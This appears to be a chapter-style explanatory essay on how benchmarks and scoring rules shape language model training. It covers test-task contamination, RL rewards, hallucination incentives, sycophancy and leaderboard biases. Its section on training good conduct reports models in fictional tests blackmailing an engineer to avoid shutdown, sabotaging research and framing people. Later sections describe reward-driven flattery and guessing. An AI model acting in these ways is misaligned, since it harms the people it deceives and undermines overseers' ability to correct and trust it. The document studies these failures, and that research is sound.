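Other sources resemble a benchmark in format more than in content. The team turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions in seven formats, which raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 compared with web pages alone but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. Format had a larger effect when the team trained on chat examples that included the special markers chatbots use to separate speakers. The GSM8K score was 0, compared with 49.4 for the same examples without markers, because the model printed the markers in its answers and the scoring program could not read those answers.

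### How much of the progress was practice

If task data has a large effect on scores, a model can lead a benchmark because its developers trained it on more of that data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimates how much of the difference in benchmark scores between older and newer models came from such training. The paper defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. This includes adding questions and answers to the training text and, less directly, choosing pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores.

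They tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around then developers began to report practices that might count as training on the test task. Newer models also tend to use more compute, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates the two effects:

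A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c marks the compute at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Most developers do not publish their training text, so the researchers could not measure how much each model had already trained on similar tasks. Instead, they fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The newer models' lead then fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models improved much more than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already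 trained on similar tasks.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately reproduced the gap by fine-tuning a copy of each sufficiently large older model on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both groups on the full practice data reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

After the same fine-tuning, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and compute explained even more of the variation than before, so the fine-tuning did not hide this difference between models. Newer models had no further advantage on average. A particular newer model could still have been better than its compute would suggest, and the study covers models from a period now well in the past.

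The advantage from practice is also partly real. A model that has practised arithmetic problems can solve more of them, and people who use it without training it further benefit. But developers usually train a pretrained model further, and the advantage may lead them to build on the wrong one. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, while the older Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After the adjustment, all three families followed about the same curve.

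Giving all models the same practice questions can also help developers who work with small proxy models. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, and the R² of a linear fit between accuracy and the logarithm of compute rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Practice could therefore make a test informative for models that would otherwise be too small for it, without replacing accuracy with bits per byte.

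### Practice questions and leaked questions

Training on the test task is different from training on leaked test questions, which a model may memorise. A model trained on other questions of the same kind should do better on new ones too, at least in the same format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested what accounted for the newer models' lead by changing the format of the tests. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators normally compare the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. Newer and older models did about equally well when scored this way. When the researchers listed the answers and asked the model to pick a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each answer's text almost removed the newer models' lead. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better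 in both formats. They seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

In an actual training corpus, tasks that resemble a benchmark are hard to separate from the benchmark's own questions. To find leaked questions in the midtraining text, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program that looks for short sequences of words from the benchmarks and, when it finds one, checks how far the match extends on either side. Many of the matches were in existing public datasets. Flan, a popular collection of instructions, consists of benchmark questions put into templates, and the program found entire validation or test sets in the sources it searched.

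The team then compared models trained with and without the matching text, and those trained with it scored noticeably higher on DROP, SQuAD and MATH. This does not prove that the model had memorised answers, because the team had removed practice questions as well as test questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned text did better on it. The Marin project's developers had seen the same result and suggested that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

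Searching for matching words also misses a lot of overlap with test questions. For post-training data, the Olmo team removed an example if it contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. A problem with the same structure but new names and numbers could easily pass. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take shortcuts, reviews earlier studies in which paraphrased test questions got past such filters and test content reached models through datasets derived from benchmarks. Some developers therefore compare meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks similar in substance.

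Even a filter that removed every test question would leave text like TinyMATH in place, since its problems exist because of the benchmark but need not appear in it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them, rather than forbidding training on such text, which they think nobody could detect or prevent.

### Choosing a checkpoint after fine-tuning

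Post-training gives developers more chances to use scores, because each run is short enough to repeat. Ettinger and colleagues also needed to repeat runs, since they had less theory to guide them than in pretraining and had to find good settings for each pretrained model by experiment.

The first step of post-training the 32-billion-weight model was fine-tuning on example answers with written-out reasoning. The team trained four copies at the same time, each at a different learning rate and each on 256 processors for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 processor-hours, or $74,000 at the team's price of $2 an hour. They then spent about 12 hours evaluating the results, merging checkpoints and confirming their choice. They used benchmark scores to select candidate checkpoints, then tested each one with a set of informal questions before choosing. The final checkpoint was a weighted average of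 two models trained at different learning rates.

In the next step, the model learns to prefer better answers over worse ones. Running this step for a full set of learning rates took about 18 hours. The team also used scores to decide how much data to train on in this step, since stopping early gave better results.

Because the team made so many comparisons, evaluation took between 10% and 20% of its compute while it worked out its recipe on 7-billion-weight models. Noise in some of these benchmarks adds to the difficulty. When the team ran each test three times on the same models, scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.25 on MATH. A one-point lead on GPQA is therefore a poor reason to prefer one learning rate over another.

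The team also used benchmark scores to choose the training data. They started from a base of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding requests with precise requirements for the form of the answer raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such requirements, from 35.7 to 70.4. These requests also lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Almost every category improved the score on at least one benchmark, and the final collection included examples from each.

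### Turning the scoring rule into a reward

Fine-tuning on example answers still trains the model to minimize a prediction loss. Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers resembles the benchmark more closely, because it rewards the model's own answers when they pass the check.

The Olmo team used a different checker for each kind of task. For mathematics, the checker puts the model's answer into a standard form and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the checker runs the model's program on test cases. For instruction following, it gives a reward only if the answer meets every requirement. Chat has no such test, so another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

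For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. The training program computes an advantage for each one by subtracting the group's average reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and three are correct. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. The program then changes the weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. To do this, it multiplies the slope of each answer's probability by that answer's advantage. It doesn't need the slope of the score, so it can train on exact-match accuracy even though that score has no useful slope.

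If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team filtered out such groups. Before training the 7-billion-weight model, it also removed problems that the model already solved in at least six of eight attempts. A model can therefore learn from a checker only on problems it already solves some of the time, which is one reason developers prepare it with worked reasoning in midtraining.

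In the notation of the first section, reinforcement learning looks for

w(d) = arg max over w of R(w, d)

where R is the average reward on the training problems. If the checker follows the benchmark's scoring rule, R and the benchmark score B differ only in their questions. The benchmark itself still plays no part in the inner optimisation, but something very close to it does.

Ettinger and colleagues first trained their 32-billion-parameter model in this way for 750 steps. They later continued training to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 processors.

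| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, graded by a model) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
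| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Scores rose on tasks that a program can check. The largest gains were on the two instruction benchmarks, where the training tasks were especially close to the tests because the team took the requirements in its training prompts from IFEval itself and from the training part of IFBench. Chat scores fell by almost ten points, although about a fifth of the training prompts were chat prompts with answers graded by a model. A model's grade is apparently a less dependable reward than a program's check, at least when the test uses a different grader. Safety improved a great deal without any training prompts devoted to it, so abilities that aren't rewarded don't always get worse.

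In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, observed that models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. One possible explanation he offered is that developers take inspiration from the evaluations when they design reinforcement learning tasks, perhaps without intending to, because they want good scores at release. Olmo 3's instruction prompts are a documented example of this practice, but the example doesn't show whether the practice explains the gap, since companies may also be slow to adopt capable models.

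In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose a different reason for uneven abilities. They suggest that models can learn little about some mental functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking or learning throughout life, because these functions shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from text and other records of it. They also find that current benchmarks concentrate on what models already do well. If they are right, writing checkers for more tasks would help only where someone can first define a correct answer.

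### Training good conduct directly and indirectly

Developers also use tests to change how a model behaves. An improvement that doesn't extend beyond the test can be dangerous here, because people may rely on the score as evidence that the model is safe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of improving such a score at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

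The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In the best-known test, the model works as an agent in a company, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds emails about the engineer's affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

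Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of situations similar to the test, had the model respond, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated responses with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses reached the same decisions but more often explained the ethical reasons for them, and training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

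The other approach used conversations in which a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks the model for advice. The model gives a careful answer, but it faces no dilemma of its own and takes no action.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
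| Cases like the test, good decisions with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to people | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The result also depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the same kind of advice, though also unlike the test, left misbehaviour at 19%.

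On these three tests alone, a developer's only reason to prefer training on advice would be that it needs fewer resources. But in a separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on test-like cases brought no improvement, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on test-like cases, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from those cases it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

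Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test cases is risky because it removes a warning sign but leaves most of the problem. Similarly, in the grammar experiments, a gain on one sentence pattern did not carry over to a shorter version of it.

The tests still had some influence on the advice data, because the researchers tried many versions of their datasets and used the three tests to see which worked. But they kept the test situations out of the training data, so a better score had to come from something the model could apply elsewhere. The separate audit let them check this.

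They also extended the indirect approach to documents. The model misbehaved more when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which suggested that it was relying on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. They therefore trained a pretrained model on computer-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though this experiment had a different starting point from the one in the table. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

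Later training could have undone these gains. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm, and the versions that had been trained on the documents kept their advantage. This result is encouraging, but those tasks reward good conduct, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would protect a model from tasks that reward cheating. A separate Anthropic study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, did not test whether its improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

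The researchers also varied the chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the request the same and added longer background instructions and descriptions of tools the model did not need. Misbehaviour on the three tests then fell faster during training, even though the model never acted as an agent in these tasks.

Some of what the trained models learned stayed tied to the name "Claude" in the documents. They gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks about a question of values than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap, although it never misbehaved on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

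## How scoring rules produce behaviour nobody asked for

When the Olmo team used reinforcement learning to train its models on mathematics problems, the checker gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer, although most users would prefer it to a confident mistake. A developer may choose such a rule just to count correct answers, but the rule also determines which responses are rewarded when a model is unsure.

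### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p)c

That is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

If errors lose no points, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, and a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. To set the threshold at t, the tester deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error has the same effect.

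If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and wrong answers carry no penalty, it can expect 30 points from answering them all and 0 from abstaining. If each wrong answer loses one point, answering them all has an expected score of 30 − 70 = −40, so the model should abstain. A quarter-point penalty would be too small to change the model's best choice from answering to abstaining, because answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%.

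Reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess without the model working out that guessing scores better. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and the difference is the reply's advantage. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a hard question, of which two are correct, three are wrong and three decline to answer. If correct replies earn 1 and all others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct reply has an advantage of 0.75, and every other reply has −0.25. The five attempts have an average advantage of 0.15, so training makes answering more likely and declining less likely. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average reward is −0.125. Declining then has an advantage of 0.125 and the attempts average −0.075, so training makes declining more likely and answering less likely.

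Developers who only compare finished models also encourage guessing, but less strongly. If they rank two equally knowledgeable checkpoints by accuracy, the one that guesses more will score higher.

### Why false answers arise and why they persist

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this incentive to explain why models still make up facts after years of work on the problem. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. One part of their argument is about pretraining, and the other is about everything after it.

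Pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will later meet one that it never saw. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is

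error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts seen once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20%, 364 possible wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus δ.

The argument depends on δ being small, meaning that the model is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if the statements it assigns high probability are, taken together, as common in its output as in the training text. If they weren't, scaling their probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, and gradient descent should find that improvement. A model that declined to respond whenever it lacked the answer would avoid the errors, but it would have a large δ and a higher loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucinations are therefore not inevitable, since a program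 with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else.

Post-training could teach a model to do something similar, and several methods do reduce hallucinations. The second part of the argument is that developers judge these methods mainly by tests that count abstaining as failure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks, drawn from four leaderboards, give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, IFEval and MATH, which the Olmo team also used. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

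They argue that adding a benchmark for hallucination would not be enough. Suppose a team averages the scores from nine accuracy tests and one test that penalises errors. If making the model more cautious lowers its score by 3 points on each accuracy test and raises it by 20 on the tenth test, the average still falls by 0.7. Other bad habits are easier to fix by adding a test. One test is enough to stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

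The incentive follows from arithmetic, but how much it contributes to hallucination in released models has to be measured. The direct way to do this would be to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that accuracy can favour the less reliable model. In a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), they compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once without further instructions and once with an instruction never to abstain.

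| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points and makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The last two rows suggest that GPT-5-mini already had slightly more knowledge and scored lower because it declined to guess.

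### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers penalise errors and state the penalty in the prompt. Testers might, for example, instruct a model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. Some school examinations have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want testers to add such rules to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software.

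Researchers had penalised errors before, usually without telling the model. Developers are left to argue about the size of a hidden penalty, and a model tuned for one penalty will be outscored under another. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle score best under all of them, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

To see how the rule would affect a developer's choice, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with this check.

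| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

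A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who penalised errors would adopt it for all four, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. Most of the change in incentive therefore comes from the penalty itself. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removes the check's conflict with accuracy, partly because the model then picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when errors carry no penalty.

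Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy by 9 points, so an ordinary accuracy ranking had understated its knowledge relative to the other three models.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test that does so is less like real use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" treats a slightly wrong date the same as a dangerous medical error, and gives no credit for hedging or asking the user a useful question. They cite a penalty already in use, the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

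### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The proposal assumes that a model can adjust its answers to the penalty. The four models in that experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, the score for never answering.

Smaller models do worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints from the post-training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. The prompt gave 75% credit for abstaining, and the checkpoints abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%.

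The stated threshold hardly mattered. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. The models had mostly reacted to the wording, so a tester who saw abstention jump from 20% to 91% might wrongly conclude that they had understood the penalty.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the average was 0.037. Some checkpoints partly relied on their own estimate of whether the answer was correct instead of the stated probability, so the result doesn't show exactly where the failure lies.

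Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. This released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, every checkpoint scored higher this way than with the extra line in the prompt, and at 75% there was no clear difference on average. But the method depends on setting up the conversion with suitable questions. When Moon set it up on general trivia and applied it to a set with many obscure facts, it scored worse at 75% than never answering would have.

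Training on the rule itself brought mixed results. Moon fine-tuned the final Olmo 3 model on 2,276 trivia questions to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which was not in its training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, learned more from the training and scored above zero at a threshold it had not been trained on.

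These models are small, and developers did not design them for this kind of test. Still, a benchmark with stated penalties would reward an ability that developers can't yet produce by training on a few penalties. Developers might instead find a phrase or format that makes a model abstain about as often as the test requires.

### How often leading models guess

Released models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

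Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + not answered)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

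The rate does not measure how many wrong answers a user will get. Suppose one model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 50% (10 wrong answers out of the 20 questions it did not get right). Another model gets 30 right, gets 14 wrong, and declines 56. It gives more wrong answers, but its rate is only 20% (14 out of 70). A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

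These figures also do not establish what caused the differences. Google may have penalised errors in training or selected models using a score that penalised them, but a different prompt instruction or effort setting could produce the same numbers. Instructions can have a large effect. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's rate by the same formula is 25% when it gets the question alone and 98% when the prompt forbids abstaining, with no change in its weights.

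Not every answer marked wrong is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a common human misconception, possibly with high confidence. Penalising errors gives a model no reason to abstain when it is confidently wrong. A grader that looks for exact matches may also reject a valid answer missing from its list.

### Approval as a score

Many requests have no reference answer, so developers ask people which replies they like. A model can then raise its score by pleasing people as well as by helping them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act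 on impulse.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company published a fuller account on 2 May.

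According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains model updates by reinforcement learning with several separately weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

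A scoring rule can reward flattery without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a user describes a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply wins whenever approval's weight exceeds one third, even though both signals are reasonable.

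Most of OpenAI's checks supported releasing the new model. Results from its offline tests generally looked good, including those for behaviour. These tests cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also gave the model to a small share of users in a trial, and they seemed to like it. It judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

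The warning came from expert testers who had talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before and was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague concerns, and it released the model because users had liked it.

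The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. It relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training reward, so successful training would be expected to raise approval whether the model had become more helpful or only more agreeable. The offline tests were more independent of the new reward, but they didn't measure the behaviour that had changed. Both accounts are OpenAI's own reconstructions, and in the second, OpenAI calls its view of the causes an early assessment.

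OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block releases over issues such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when trial results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback. That could reduce flattery that users later regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

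### Length and style in preference votes

Public leaderboards also rank models by approval. On LMArena, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, compares this to a blind taste test. Voting works for tasks such as creative writing, where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance. It also doesn't require anyone to define "better", and Findeis lists length, position and style among the hidden biases researchers have found in such votes.

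A common way to turn votes into a ranking is to give each model a strength, β, and fit the strengths to the results:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

When people vote between two models' replies on a leaderboard, a long answer with headings and bulleted lists can look more thorough than a short one, and many voters won't check whether the extra material is true. The leaderboard can cancel a preference for the reply on the left by placing the models at random, but this doesn't cancel a preference for long replies, because one model may consistently write longer ones. The model's rating then partly reflects length and formatting, which gives a developer who wants to rank higher a reason to train for more of both.

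Style correction estimates this effect from the votes and removes it. The analyst adds a term for the difference in style:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γx)))

Here x is how much longer A's reply is than B's, and γ is the influence of length, which the analyst estimates together with the strengths. LMArena's version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's reply is longer 80% of the time. A wins 65% of votes when its reply is longer and 40% when B's is. Let x be 1 when A's reply is longer and −1 when B's is. The two win rates correspond to exponents of about 0.6 and −0.4, so β_A − β_B is 0.1 and γ is 0.5. With replies of equal length, A would win about 52% of the time, so most of its lead came from writing longer replies.

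The correction relies on votes in which the usually brief model happened to write more. It also treats length as separate from quality, which is only partly true. Some answers are longer because they include a step that the reader needs, and the formula would take away credit for that as well. It removes only the features that someone has thought to count, so flattery in a short, plain reply would pass through untouched. And it changes the ranking without changing the votes. A developer who uses the raw votes as a training reward would still be rewarding length. (Private testing on public leaderboards is a separate way to climb them.)

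Language models can replace human voters at lower cost, but Findeis notes that they share many human biases and add their own, such as a preference for their own output. Findeis developed Inverse Constitutional AI to find biases that nobody has listed. The method searches for written principles, such as a preference for a more confident tone, that would explain a set of votes. Developers can use it to see which traits the votes encourage before they train a model on them.

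## When a higher score does not mean a better model

Every benchmark score is partly luck, because a test contains only some of the questions it might have contained. A developer who compares two models can allow for this with a margin of error. But developers usually compare many more than two, and the top scorer is often one that the questions happened to suit.

### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer trains 25 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 25 scores will be on average 1.97 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 82.5%. That is right at the edge of the usual 95% interval, which is valid only for a model chosen before seeing the scores.

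All the variants are equally good in this case, so picking the winner is harmless unless developers treat the 2.5 points as a real improvement and, for instance, adopt a slower architecture to get them. If the variants do differ, a worse one can also outscore a better one by luck.

Variants of one model don't err independently, though. They all answer the same 1,000 questions, so, as in a comparison of two checkpoints, only the questions on which they differ can separate them. If any two variants differ in this way on a share d of the n questions, the winner's expected advantage from luck is about

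m × √(d / 2n)

where m is 1.97 for 25 variants and grows slowly with their number. The table gives the result in percentage points for 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%.

| Variants tested | Independent errors (d = 32%) | d = 15% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The middle column is close to what Mania, Miller and colleagues measured for 66 image classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). The classifiers were tested on ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a photograph. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement also stayed high among models found by large automatic searches over settings and architectures. Variants from a single laboratory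 share most of their training text, so they may well agree even more often.

### When each choice depends on the last score

In the table, the developer trains every variant before looking at any score, but in the development cycle each score influences what the developer tries next, which can do far more damage.

In an extreme case, a developer knows nothing about the subject of a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and submits 100 lists of random answers. The best list scores about 54%. The developer then reverses the answers in every list that scored below 50% and submits the majority answer to each question across all 100 lists. This new list will score about 60%, although it would get only 50% on new questions, because each earlier score gave a little information about the correct answers to this test and the majority vote combined that information.

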